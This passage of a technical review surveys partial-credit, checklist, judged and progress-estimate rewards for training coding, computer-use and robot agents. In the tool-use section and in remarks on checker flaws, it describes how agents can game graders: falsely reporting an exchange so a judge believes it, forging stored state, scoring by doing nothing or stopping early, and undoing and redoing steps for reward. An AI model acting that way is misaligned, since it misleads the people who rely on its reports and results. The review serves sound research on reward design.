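Training no longer reinforces patches that do nothing, but it now treats the patch that broke 50 tests as no worse than one that does nothing. CodeLift can't determine whether those tests check one function or 50, because it uses only the fact that they failed together, and eight patches are a small sample for working that out.

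CodeLift also scores the code at intermediate points. Whenever the agent runs its own tests, the system saves a copy of the repository and later runs the hidden tests on it. The system then splits the rollout into segments wherever the hidden test results changed. Each segment's advantage is the score of the code at the end of that segment minus the average final score of the other rollouts in the group.

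In one rollout, an agent corrected how NumPy reads version numbers and passed all eight tests, then rewrote the same code and broke five of them. Credit based only on the final patch would have given both steps −0.52. Credit based on snapshots gave the repair +0.14 and the rewrite −0.52. In another rollout, an agent added a correct version check to the web library aiohttp but forgot an import, which it added later. The segment with the missing import got −0.86, which also penalized the version check, even though the final patch kept it.

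Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, on 4,455 repository issues. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real, human-checked GitHub issues, and on the 266 Python issues in the harder SWE-bench Pro. The harmonic mean in the table is 2fp/(f + p), where f is the share of fail-to-pass tests the patch passes and p is the share of pass-to-pass tests it passes. A patch that does nothing scores zero because its f is zero.

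| Reward | Verified, pass@1 | Pro, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.00% | 12.17% |
| All tests pass | 34.63% | 16.54% |
| Harmonic mean of pass rates | 34.45% | 16.92% |
| VeRPO, adapted to repositories | 34.45% | 19.50% |
| Harmonic mean with snapshots | 35.55% | 19.36% |
| CodeLift without snapshots | 35.83% | 19.88% |
| CodeLift | 38.30% | 20.16% |

The raw pass rate isn't in the table because training with it collapsed. The agent fell below its starting score and stayed there, and the team stopped the run after 50 of the planned 200 steps. Training also collapsed when the team gave difficult tests fixed extra weight. It didn't collapse with the harmonic mean, but the agent did no better on Verified than with the all-tests-pass reward.

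CodeLift scored 3.7 points higher than all-tests-pass on Verified, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 5.3 points. The interval covers only the choice of test issues, because the team trained each method once. A second training run could shift the result by an unknown amount. A lucky run is less likely because CodeLift's validation score stayed between 35.8% and 36.2% late in training, while the all-tests-pass score moved between 30.4% and 35.0%. A second model trained on different issues also improved, by 2.2 points at pass@4 with RLOO and 4.4 with GRPO, which is further evidence against a lucky run.

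The effect of the snapshots is harder to judge. They account for 2.5 of the 3.7 points gained on Verified, but the paper reports only 1,047 intermediate segments in 210 training batches of 512 rollouts, or about one per hundred rollouts. A correction this rare may not explain such a large gain. On Pro, grouping the tests accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

### Zero for breaking anything

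A hard rule can replace the weighting of old tests against new ones, as in the reward that Mehta and colleagues use:

R = (share of requested checks met) × (1 if every pass-to-pass test still passes, otherwise 0).

An agent therefore can't make up for breaking a feature by adding new ones, however many it adds. In the dask example, the patches that fix half the bug score 0.5 and the other five score 0. The advantages are +1.29 and −0.77, the same as CodeLift's, although this rule needs no group statistics.

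Under this rule, however, a complete fix that breaks one old test scores the same as an empty patch. If every patch in a group either breaks something or achieves nothing, they all score the same and the group again provides no training signal. Unreliable tests are also a problem, as they are for the all-tests-pass reward. If each of 471 old tests failed at random once in a thousand runs, 38% of perfect patches would score zero.

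The rule also doesn't change how the requested checks count. In one task with 20 requirements, the untrained model put two functions in the wrong part of the program, and this one mistake caused 16 of 137 tests to fail. Another requirement might have only one test. Surge AI's experts write specifications in which each requirement has its own checks, but the reward still counts checks rather than requirements. The reward also doesn't grade how the agent worked, which rubric scores for coding runs can do.

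Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, for one pass through 1,000 repository tasks and 700 terminal tasks. The terminal tasks have no pass-to-pass tests, so their reward is the share of criteria met. The model improved on all six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After | 95% interval for the gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | −0.2 to 9.7 |
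| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | −3.2 to 42.3 |

Several of these intervals include zero, but the combined improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001, counting the overlapping Terminal-Bench 3 and 4 once). Four of the benchmarks came out after the team had collected its training tasks, so the model can't have trained on them.

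Training on these tasks with this reward worked, but the experiment doesn't show that partial credit was the reason, because the paper reports no control run with an all-tests-pass reward and none without the rule about old tests. The tasks themselves may explain the gains. They come from Surge AI, which employs the authors and supplies such tasks, so the company has an interest in showing the tasks' value.

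The untrained model's failures on DeepSWE suggest that partial credit could reward progress that an all-or-nothing reward would miss. Its median failed attempt passed 86% of the requested checks. Only 16% of failed attempts broke any old tests, so the regression rule would have less to correct.

### Keeping the pass-or-fail reward

Groups of attempts that give no training signal can also become informative without partial credit. In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the all-tests-pass reward for software agents but change where the attempts start. A pass-or-fail reward is most informative when about half of the attempts succeed. A group of eight attempts with four successes has 16 success-failure pairs to learn from, while a group with one success has seven.

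If most attempts at a task fail, one method replays the opening steps of an earlier successful attempt and lets the agent continue from there. If most succeed, it starts the agent from the opening steps of a failed attempt. Passing the easy tests earns no reward, so the biases of the pass rate don't arise. But the method can't help with a task the agent has never solved, because there is no successful attempt to replay.

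## How are tool-use and computer-use tasks graded item by item?

Outside programming, tasks rarely come with a test suite, so a developer who wants a partial score has to supply the items. Some items are state checks on a database, file or application. Others are judged items, which are criteria that a language model applies after reading the transcript of the agent's messages, tool calls and results. In the shop, the two kinds of item cover different things.

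| Event | State check | Judged item |
|---|---|---|
| The agent looks up the order | No record changes, so there is nothing to check | The call and its result are in the transcript |
| The customer agrees before the write | The database doesn't record it | The judge can find it but may misread the reply |
| The agent charges the wrong card | The stored payment method shows it | The judge has to notice the mismatch |
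| The agent reports an exchange it never made | There is no exchange in the database | The judge may believe the report |

The last row describes the main danger of judged items, since the agent wrote much of what the judge reads. State checks are harder for the agent to sway with its own text, but they need an application that records the relevant state. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) notes that graphical interfaces often provide objective evidence, such as a page address or a confirmed database transaction. It also warns that ambiguous goals and reward hacking remain problems.

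### Checking the state of a website

*InfiniteWeb* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates whole websites for training agents that operate a browser through screenshots. For each site, it writes the pages, the data, eight to ten tasks and a program to check each task. The site keeps its data in the browser's storage, where the checker can read it. Besides ordinary records such as the contents of a cart, the site saves a note whenever the agent completes a key step, such as submitting a search or viewing a product. A state check can then give credit for searching, which would otherwise leave no record. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) uses similar notes to link events in the interface to changes in the data and progress on the task.

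One InfiniteWeb task is to subscribe to a restaurant's newsletter with weekly specials. The checker adds up three results:

- 0.35 if a saved note shows an attempt with a valid email address and the weekly specials selected
- 0.30 if a stored subscription matches that attempt
- 0.35 if the site's confirmation refers to the same subscription

The published code for this checker has a flaw that gives 0.35 to an agent that does nothing. Its last check compares the subscription number in the confirmation with the number in the attempt. When the agent does nothing, both numbers are missing, and JavaScript treats the missing values as equal. An agent that creates a subscription without the weekly specials and never reaches the confirmation scores only 0.30.

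Human reviewers approved 95 of the 100 generated tasks they examined, but they looked at whether the checker correctly recognizes a completed task, so they could easily miss that an idle agent scores 0.35. Running the checker on the untouched site, where the score should be 0, would reveal the error.

The saved notes also guard against cheating, because an agent that writes a subscription directly into storage leaves no note that it filled in the form. But the notes are in the same storage as the records, so an agent that can run code in the browser could forge both.

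Partial scores gave a training signal on more tasks. When a seven-billion-parameter model attempted 4,000 tasks four times each, the four rewards differed on 174 tasks under pass/fail grading and on 767 under partial grading. On the other 81% of tasks, all four attempts earned the same reward even under partial grading, so they gave no signal. Training on 600 tasks with partial credit raised the model's success on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, from 24.5% to 31.4%. The same training on websites built by Claude Code raised it only to 25.2%, so the quality of the sites mattered. The team did not train a model with pass/fail rewards on the same sites, so the contribution of partial credit is unknown.

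*CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two coding agents to prevent bad checkers. One builds the starting state and a correctly finished state. The other writes the checker from the task description and can inspect both states, but not the scripts that produced them. When a single agent did both jobs, its checker tended to test whether the construction steps had happened instead of whether the task was complete.

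The CUA-Gym checker scores each task from 0 to 1 by adding up small criteria. A coordinating agent sends the work back until the score distinguishes the starting state from the finished one. Language models then vote on whether the task is clear and hard to cheat, and a stronger agent attempts it to confirm that the score matches actual success. This process produced 32,112 tasks in 110 environments. After a supervised warm-up and reinforcement learning on about a third of them, a 35-billion-parameter model improved from 54.5% to 62.1% on OSWorld-Verified, and a 397-billion-parameter model from 62.2% to 72.6%.

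*Qwen-CUA* (2026) applies the approach to about 40,000 tasks. Its checkers inspect the final state and give partial credit where a task allows it. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. On the harder OSWorld 2.0, the trained model had an average partial score of 48.4% but completed only 18.5% of the tasks. Its predecessor, Qwen3.7, had a partial score of 22.5% and completed 2.5%.

Some of the Qwen-CUA tasks also train the agent to ask questions, although no graded item checks whether it asks. A simulated user has a fact that the task description leaves out, so the agent is unlikely to produce the right final state unless it asks. This method doesn't work for the shop's confirmation, because the confirmation isn't recorded in the database.

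### Checklists written from old dialogues

CM2, the checklist method by Zhang and colleagues, is for tasks with no application to inspect. The team filtered 310,000 synthetic conversations between users and tool-using assistants down to 30,000, then used 8,000 of the more complex ones for reinforcement learning. When the agent calls a tool exactly as the original assistant did, it gets the recorded response. Otherwise, a language model makes up a plausible one. There is no database behind the tools, so a grader cannot check its state.

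GPT-5 reads each finished conversation and writes a checklist for every user request, covering all the agent's turns up to its reply. This costs about $0.10 per conversation. Each item includes a quote of the passage it came from as evidence and specifies which output to examine: a tool call, a tool result, the agent's reasoning or its reply. In a conversation about buying a van, one item checks whether the agent suggested cheaper options instead of writing a caption once the payment exceeded the user's $500 target. That item has a weight of 0.2, and the weights for each request add up to 1.

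GPT-5 is instructed to accept different operations that lead to the same result and to leave out failed attempts in the original conversation. This makes the checklist less dependent on one sequence of operations, although GPT-5 still has only one example of how to handle the request.

During training, a 30-billion-parameter model answers the checklist questions after each of the agent's turns. An item passes only if the relevant output is present, the pass condition holds and none of the listed failure examples applies. The team chose yes-or-no questions because small random differences in open-ended scores can change which rollouts training reinforces.

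The agent earns an item on the turn when it goes from unmet to met, provided all its prerequisites were met before that turn. Suppose writing the exchange requires the result of an order look-up. An agent that guesses the order number, writes the exchange and looks the order up afterwards gets no credit for the write. The score for the whole rollout is

R = (1/L) · Σ over requests Σ over items (weight × 1 if earned, otherwise 0),

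where L is the number of user requests in the rollout.

The user's messages come from the original conversation and don't adapt to what the agent does. GPT-5 therefore marks an item as strict if the next message makes sense only when the agent has satisfied it. If the agent replies before satisfying all the strict items, the rollout stops.

As written, the formula can reward stopping early, because L counts only the requests the rollout reached. A rollout that stops after scoring 0.7 on its first request gets 0.7, while one that scores 1, 0.6 and 0.4 on three requests gets 0.67. Dividing by the number of requests in the original conversation would fix this.

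### How finely CM2 assigns credit

Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of turning the same checklist results into advantages.

| Level | What the method compares across the group | Which turns share the result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rollout | Average score over all requests | Every turn in the rollout |
| User request | Score on that request | The turns spent on that request |
| Single turn | Each item still open at that turn | That turn only |

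The finest level of grading scores each turn on its open items, which are those whose prerequisites are met but which are not yet met themselves. Let b be the share of rollouts in the group that earn an item. A turn on which the item is open gets 1 − b if the rollout earns the item on that turn or later, and −b if it never does. If three of four shop agents obtain confirmation, each turn on which confirmation is open gets +0.25 for those three agents and −0.75 for the fourth. A turn with several open items gets the weighted average of their scores.

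Single-turn credit raised the score on held-out conversations fastest at first, followed by credit per request and then credit for the whole rollout. Training later collapsed with both finer kinds of credit, earlier and more severely with single-turn credit, while the score kept improving with whole-rollout credit. The team attributes this to random errors by the judge and the simulated tools, which finer credit feeds into training more often. They therefore kept the detailed checklist but gave each rollout a single advantage. They expect finer credit could work with a more reliable judge.

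The curves plot the checklist score, so they show how well each version learned to satisfy the judge. The final model, which used whole-rollout credit and groups of 48, was also tested on separate benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Supervised warm-up | More supervised training | CM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-bench | 18.6% | 18.4% | 26.8% |
| BFCL-V4, multi-turn tool use | 19.4% | 26.8% | 36.5% |
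| BFCL-V4, web search | 14.0% | 13.5% | 27.5% |
| ToolSandbox | 56.2 | 55.3 | 68.2 |

The second and third columns use the same 8,000 conversations, so the extra data doesn't explain the gain. The eight-billion-parameter agent also outscored its own judge on every benchmark in the table except τ²-Bench, where the judge reached 32.0%. Checking a narrow criterion is apparently easier than completing the task. The only alternative the team trained was imitation. They didn't train an agent using one overall verdict per rollout, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from splitting the judgment into items.

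### Judged scores on top of test results

Coding agents already have tests, so a judge can supplement the verdict instead of replacing it. In *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a rubric for each software issue. The rubric covers which files and functions the agent should examine, what kind of edit the fix needs, and how many steps are reasonable. A second model, trained on pairs of better and worse rollouts, reads the finished rollout and gives it a rubric score s between 0 and 1. The reward is equivalent to

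R = γ × (1 if the tests pass, otherwise 0) + (1 − γ)s,

with γ between 0.5 and 1. If γ is 0.7, failed rollouts score at most 0.3 and successful ones at least 0.7, so a well-organized failure never outranks a messy success.

Han and colleagues compared this reward with tests alone on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, starting both versions from the same checkpoint. The rubric raised the success rate of a 4-billion-parameter model from 36.2% to 38.9% and that of a 30-billion-parameter model from 61.1% to 63.5%, which amounts to 12 to 14 more solved issues per model. Both models also used about 10% fewer tokens, as expected, since the rubric favours short rollouts.

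*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) uses a single learned score with no separate criteria. A judge model reads the whole rollout and predicts whether it resolved the issue, and the score is the probability it assigns to "yes". The reward is this score plus 1 if the tests pass, plus 0 if they fail, or minus 0.5 if the agent doesn't finish. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent trained with this combined reward scored 54.8%, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. Training on the learned score alone gave faster progress at first but weaker results later. On other benchmarks, combining the two also gave small gains, and a bad judge caused a large loss.

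| Reward during training | SWE-Bench Live (Lite) | SWE-Bench Multilingual | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 30.0% |
| Learned score only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 31.3% |
| Both | 22.4% | 35.7% | 32.5% |
| Poorly calibrated learned score | 12.0% | 21.0% | 15.0% |

A judge can do well on the usual test, picking the best of several finished rollouts, and still fail as a reward. Shum and colleagues compared two early judges that improved success by similar amounts on this test, 4.7 and 4.5 points. When used as rewards, one gave steady improvement and the other made training collapse. The judge that made training collapse was worse at discrimination, meaning that it more often scored a failed rollout above a successful one. It was also worse calibrated, meaning that its scores matched the actual chance of success less closely. Because it had both weaknesses, the comparison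 doesn't show which one caused the collapse.

The agent can also be its own judge. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes behavioural self-rewarding, in which the current policy compares pairs of its own failed rollouts and picks the one that made more useful progress. The policy sees the correct patch while judging but not while solving. The resulting ranking adds between −0.15 and +0.15 to each failed rollout's reward. To make the judge harder to persuade, the method removes the agent's private reasoning from the transcript and tells the judge to ignore confidence, length and style.

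With a 14-billion-parameter model, this raised average success on SWE-bench Verified from 31.0% to 33.2%. A control run with random rewards of the same size reached 30.9%. The chance of solving an issue in at least one of three attempts rose from 45.0% to 46.6% with the real ranking but fell to 42.8% with random rewards. So breaking the ties between failures is not enough. The ranking has to contain some information, though it doesn't have to be very accurate. The policy's choices matched a stronger model's with an F1 score of only about 0.6 to 0.7, where guessing would give about 0.5.

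Wu and colleagues also tried a rubric that judged each rollout on its own, item by item. It brought no clear improvement in early experiments, and they didn't tune it further. Like RLOO, their method doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the ±0.15 stays small. In a group where every rollout fails, GRPO would scale the ±0.15 up to full-sized advantages.

### Weights, overlapping items and errors

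Weights can give two very different mistakes the same score. In the newsletter task, an agent that correctly signs up for the weekly specials but doesn't reach the confirmation scores 0.65. An agent that signs up without the specials and gets a confirmation also scores 0.65, although its user has the wrong subscription.

Items that always pass or fail together act as one item with their combined weight. If the shop agent fetches the wrong order, the checks on the order's status, the returned item and the replacement may all fail. CodeLift merges tests that have identical results across a group, which could also work here. In the newsletter checker, all three checks rely on the note from the attempt, so if the site fails to save that note, a completed subscription scores 0 instead of 0.65.

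Splitting a judgment into items can reduce noise if the errors are independent. If a judge gets 10% of its answers wrong, the standard deviation of the error is 0.3 for a single pass/fail verdict and about 0.095 for the average of ten equally weighted items. Averaging doesn't help if the judge accepts one false statement that affects all ten items.

Judge errors also add noise to groups that should give no training signal. If eight shop agents do the same thing and get stuck, state checks give them all the same score. But a judge that answers four questions about each agent, with the same 10% error rate, has only a 3% chance of getting all 32 answers right. GRPO would then reinforce some of these identical rollouts and penalize others.

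Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, correct for errors in a judge that looks at the final screenshot. Suppose a judge passes a share a of failed attempts and rejects a share b of successful ones. The standard correction replaces its verdict v, which is 0 or 1, with

(v − a) / (1 − a − b),

which on average equals the true outcome. In GRPO this correction has no effect, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancel it. Constant error rates weaken the signal but still favour better policies, provided a + b is below 1. The correction can't help with errors the agent learns to cause, such as a false report that the judge tends to believe, because a then rises during training.

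State checks cost more to write than to run. An InfiniteWeb site costs about $1.93 to generate, or roughly 20 cents per task, and its checkers then run as ordinary code. With judged items, most of the computation happens during training. Wu and colleagues' comparisons added about 20% to training time. In CM2, checking five items at each of six turns across 48 rollouts requires up to 1,440 answers from the judge for a single user request. Judging only the finished transcript would reduce this to 240, but the judge would then have to work out whether the agent met each prerequisite in time.

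## Can a model learn to estimate how far a task has progressed?

A model can learn to estimate progress fairly well for successful attempts. Recent estimators put the frames of a successful robot video in almost the right order, even without training on that task. Using their estimates to train a policy has worked less reliably, because a failed attempt can look a lot like progress.

A progress estimator is a function

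pₜ = f(g, hₜ),

where g is the goal, hₜ is what the agent has seen and done up to turn t, and pₜ runs from 0 (nothing achieved) to 1 (task complete). A checklist needs new items for every task, whereas one estimator can score tasks it has never seen. Estimators differ in how much of the history they use. According to the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), some look only at the current observation, some read a sequence, and others compare observations.

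### Labels that nobody has to write

Training an estimator requires examples with known progress, but recordings of agents rarely include that information. The easiest label to produce is the position in a successful rollout, so that turn t out of T gets t/T. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines the progress of an expert robot this way. But position labels give every turn equal credit, and they can't fall when the agent makes things worse. *UR-VC* (2026) adjusted such labels to fit images of a robot handling cloth. In 13.4% of frames, the adjusted progress fell noticeably over about the next 1.7 seconds, for example when the robot's grip slipped and the cloth wrinkled again.

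A second source of labels is the set of steps that successful rollouts have in common. A pretrained vision-language model, which takes both images and text, can also estimate progress without labels. It can rate shuffled video frames by how complete the task looks, or the developer can use the probability it assigns to the statement that the task is complete.

### Recipes for a phone app

*PROGRM* (2025) uses the steps shared by successful rollouts to train ProgRM, a progress estimator for agents that operate graphical interfaces. For each task, a program groups successful rollouts by similar actions. It then finds each group's longest common subsequence, the longest list of actions that appears in the same order in every rollout in the group, though not necessarily back to back. This list is the group's recipe. A task can have several recipes, so a second valid route doesn't count as failure.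 Typed text only has to match approximately.

To label a new rollout, the program picks the recipe that the rollout completes most fully. A turn that matches step κ of a recipe with L steps gets the label κ/L, and any other turn keeps the label of the most recent matching turn. Suppose the shop recipe has five steps: find the customer, fetch the order, find the replacement, get confirmation and write the exchange. The table shows a failed rollout labeled both ways.

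| Turn | Position label | Recipe label |
|---|---|---|
| Find the customer | 0.17 | 0.2 |
| Look up saved cards | 0.33 | 0.2 |
| Fetch the order | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| Reopen the customer's record | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| Find the replacement | 0.83 | 0.6 |
| Give up | 1.00 | 0.6 |

The estimator is a language model with a small extra network that outputs a number p̂ between 0 and 1. It reads the goal, all earlier actions and the latest screen. For a label p*, training minimises the cross-entropy loss

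−p* log p̂ − (1 − p*) log(1 − p̂),

which is lowest when p̂ equals p*. If identical inputs have different labels, the best output is their average.

The reward for a turn is the change in the estimate, p̂ₜ − p̂ₜ₋₁. Training doesn't subtract the final estimate, so a failed rollout that ends at 0.6 keeps its partial credit. The shaping theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that this reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

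The experiments used 427 training tasks and 150 test tasks in an app for WikiHow, a site of how-to articles. The policy was a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model first trained on successful rollouts. The comparison reward came from a model trained to judge whether a whole rollout had succeeded.

| Reward | Test tasks solved | Policy's failures that the reward model accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 56.0% | – |
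| Learned success judge | 58.7% | 53% |
| ProgRM, recipe labels | 59.3% | 18% |
| ProgRM, milestones from the app's test environment | 62.0% | 4% |

The policy solved 88 tasks with the success judge, 89 with recipe labels, and 93 with the environment's milestones. The best version relied on milestones that few environments provide. The experiment also doesn't compare progress rewards with an exact outcome check, because the success judge in the second row was a model that accepted more than half of its policy's failures.

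Recipes still miss details. Some agents gave an article a thumbs-down when the task asked for a thumbs-up, and both the success judge and the recipe-trained estimator sometimes gave this a high score. On tasks like this one, which involve acting on a particular article, agents trained by imitation alone solved 84.3%, while agents trained with the estimator solved 82.4%.

Progress rewards reduced useless repetition, but the reward has to stay close to the action that earned it. Rewarding each turn for progress over the last three turns instead of one lowered success from 62.0% to 54.0%, probably because a useless action then shares the reward for a useful one just before it. About 50% more training with the one-turn reward raised success to 67.3%, but the success judge didn't get the same extra training.

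### Dividing a finished rollout into subgoals

*Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) judges each action only after the rollout has ended, because an action's value may become clear only later. Qwen3.6-27B, a general vision-language model, does all the judging. It first reads the instruction and the agent's written responses and divides the rollout into consecutive groups of actions, each with its own subgoal. It then judges each action in the context of that subgoal. The groups are based on the actions the agent took, unlike the fixed milestone lists used for other phone agents.

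The model then judges each action by whether it worked and how much it helped the subgoal. A fixed table turns these two judgments into a score. An action that worked and helped efficiently gets 0.8, a redundant one gets 0.2, and a failed or harmful one gets 0. The model judges each group in the same way, by whether it achieved its subgoal and helped the overall task, and revises these judgments after seeing all the groups. The reward for an action is

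action score × group score.

If the shop agent efficiently finds a replacement for the wrong order, the search may score 0.8. But if the judge considers the group that contains the search harmful to the task, the group scores 0. Multiplying the two scores gives the search 0, whereas averaging them would give it 0.4.

The method standardises these rewards across all actions in eight rollouts of the same task, multiplies them by 0.5 and adds them to the ordinary GRPO advantage, so an action can receive a training signal even when all eight rollouts fail. Shang and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter computer-use model, on OSWorld tasks in a browser, a spreadsheet program and a presentation program.

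| Training | Success rate, mean of three runs |
|---|---|
| None | 22.6% |
| GRPO with outcome reward | 30.4% |
| The same, plus step scores from SeekJudge | 31.4% |
| The same, plus adaptive-group scores | 34.5% |

SeekJudge is an earlier method that judges single steps. The adaptive groups did best in all three programs and beat the outcome reward by 4.1 points overall. The outcome reward here came from exact checks of the final state. This is better evidence for step-level scores than the ProgRM comparison.

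On a benchmark where people had marked every step as right or wrong, the judge found 57% of the wrong steps, but about seven in ten of the steps it flagged were not errors. Dividing the rollout made it more accurate. On another benchmark, its labels matched human labels 81.3% of the time, compared with 75.7% when it treated the whole rollout as one group and 73.7% when it was given fixed windows of five screenshots. Adding screenshots to the information used for grouping lowered agreement slightly, to 80.4%. The team suggests this is because similar screens can belong to different subgoals.

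### Ordering frames of a robot video

Robots have no tool log to inspect, so much of the work on progress estimation uses video. Generative Value Learning (Ma et al.) gives a vision-language model 30 frames from a video and asks for the percentage of the task completed at each frame. The frames are shuffled, but the prompt identifies the first frame of the video. The model makes each estimate with its earlier ones in context, which helps keep them consistent.

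When the frames were in order, Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to output steadily rising percentages whether or not the robot was succeeding. Shuffling the frames forced the model to look at the contents of each one.

The usual accuracy measure is value-order correlation, the rank correlation between the estimates and the true order of the frames. It is 1 if the estimates always rise with time, around 0 if they are unrelated to it, and −1 if they always fall. On one large robot dataset, the method scored 0.74, while asking about each frame separately scored −0.08. On 250 harder tasks for a two-armed robot, the method's median score was only 0.12, but adding one worked example of the task raised it to 0.37.

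In *TOPReward*, Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) avoid asking for percentages, which smaller open models handle badly. Their method shows the model the video up to time t, followed by a statement that the robot completes the task, and takes

rₜ = log P("True" | video up to t, instruction).

TOPReward needs no training, but it must run the model once for each point in the video. On successful attempts at 113 real robot tasks, it scored 0.94 with an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model, while Generative Value Learning scored 0.32 with the same model. Robometer, a reward model trained on robot data, scored 0.86. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a different collection, Generative Value Learning scored 0.57 and TOPReward scored 0.43, perhaps because Gemini's interface requires a chat format that weakens TOPReward.

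An estimate that always rose with time would score a perfect 1 on this measure, even if it ignored the instruction. Chen and colleagues therefore also paired successful videos with instructions for other tasks. The average log score fell from −1.68 to −5.04, which corresponds to the probability of "True" falling from about 19% to 0.6%. The method therefore uses the instruction, at least when the tasks are quite different.

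### Training robots on the estimates

Both teams then tested their estimates by training robots to imitate existing demonstrations, using the estimates to give more weight to the useful parts. This is an easier test than reinforcement learning, because the policy can't search for actions that the estimator wrongly rewards.

With Generative Value Learning, a two-armed robot improved on four of seven tasks, did equally well on one and got worse on two. Its combined score rose only from 37.5 to 40.2 out of 70. The two tasks it got worse on, opening a drawer and removing gears, had the lowest value-order correlations (0.09 and 0.19), because the overhead camera didn't show enough detail. TOPReward raised a single-armed robot's combined score on six tasks from 28.7 to 40.7 out of 60, counting partly completed attempts. Each experiment had only ten trials per task, so the results for individual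 tasks are uncertain.

Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ARS*, made a harder test using simulated videos of a robot moving one of two objects on a table. The estimator receives either the correct instruction or one about the other object. Robometer's value-order correlation with correct instructions was 0.98. With the wrong instruction, its estimate still rose during 76% of the video, although the robot never approached the named object. The estimator from *Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress* (2026) counts completed steps instead of time. Its average peak estimate for the wrong task was slightly higher than its average final estimate for the correct task.

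The Agentic Reward System (ARS), built by Hu and colleagues, uses two agents to estimate progress. The first goes through the video, zooming in where necessary, and writes a timeline of events. The second must recheck the frames to confirm or correct each event before it draws the progress curve. Both agents use Qwen3.6-27B without extra training. When ARS was given wrong instructions, its progress estimate rose during only 8% of the video.

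The team also collected 4,096 rollouts of long simulated tasks, 2,204 of which succeeded. They cut the rollouts into chunks of ten actions, kept only the chunks in which estimated progress rose, and trained a policy to imitate those.

| Data kept for imitation | Share of chunks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 44.2% |
| Progress rises according to Robometer | 89.5% | 46.8% |
| Progress rises according to TOPReward (32B) | 67.9% | 47.6% |
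| All chunks of successful rollouts | 38.5% | 52.6% |
| Progress rises according to ARS | 66.9% | 57.9% |
| Progress rises according to ARS, which also knows the outcome | 60.3% | 62.2% |
| Progress rises according to the simulator's true state | 57.2% | 66.5% |

Only ARS beat the simple rule of keeping successful rollouts, so a developer who can check outcomes may gain nothing from a weaker estimator. TOPReward kept about as much data as ARS, but its selection was worse. The model from *Large Reward Models* (2026) did worse than no selection, at 38.6%. It often repeated the same value, so few chunks showed any increase, and the policy had only 13.7% of the data to train on.

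ARS also helped a physical robot that had to fasten three screws on a washing machine. Training on demonstrations alone gave 58.0% success, and adding all the robot's own rollouts lowered this to 50.5%. Adding only the parts that ARS selected raised it to 72.0%, or 81.5% when ARS had reference images. Each figure comes from one training run and 200 trials. ARS makes about 25 model queries per simulated rollout and needs later frames to confirm earlier events, so it is better suited to selecting recorded data than to giving rewards during a rollout.

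### A vision-language model as the potential

An estimator's mistakes do less harm if training uses the estimate as a potential, because the shaping theorem holds for any potential that ends at zero. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, tested this on simulated robot arms. A small vision-language model looks at two images from the agent's rollouts and picks the one closer to the goal. A network learns a score r(s) that fits these choices, and the potential is

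Φ(s) = 0.9 / (1 + e^(−r(s))),

or 0 if s is a final state. The maximum of 0.9 keeps the potential below the reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Whenever the network changes, the system recalculates the shaping rewards of all stored experience.

The choices were often wrong. Accuracy on seven tasks ranged from 48% to 75%, while always choosing the same side would give 49.5%. One model picked the second image at least 80% of the time. Even so, the potential sped up learning on all five tasks where accuracy was above 49.5%. On a button-pressing task, where accuracy was 59%, the agent learned faster than with a hand-designed reward that used the objects' exact positions. A comparison method that added a score learned from the same kind of judgments directly to the reward interfered with learning on three of these five tasks.

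Müller and Kudenko ran a stricter test by replacing the model with a program whose error rate they could set. On a door-opening task, labels that were right at least 60% of the time sped up learning. When every label was wrong, the potential pointed away from the goal, and the agent at first learned more slowly than one trained on the goal reward alone. It still learned the task, and over 20 runs it ended up ahead of that other agent, perhaps because the wrong potential made it explore more.

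The agents in this experiment learned from single steps, as Q-learning does. In GRPO's whole-rollout advantages, the same potential would cancel.

### When progress doesn't rise with time

Agents take detours and undo their own work. Recipe labels stay level during detours, but they can't fall, so an agent that fills in a form correctly and then clears it keeps its label. Some recent robot work builds setbacks into the labels. In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026), progress falls during an error that annotators have marked, no faster than it rose before, and then climbs more steeply during the recovery. *Grana* (2026) resets progress within a subtask when the robot visibly regresses, such as while inserting a screw. *Not All Actions Contribute Equally* (2026) shows a progress estimate that dips when a person controlling the robot makes a mistake and lifts a cylinder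 back up to adjust it.

An estimate that can fall also stops an agent from collecting rewards by undoing and redoing a step, much as the simulated cyclist did by riding in circles. It no longer prevents this if training sets negative changes in the estimate to zero.

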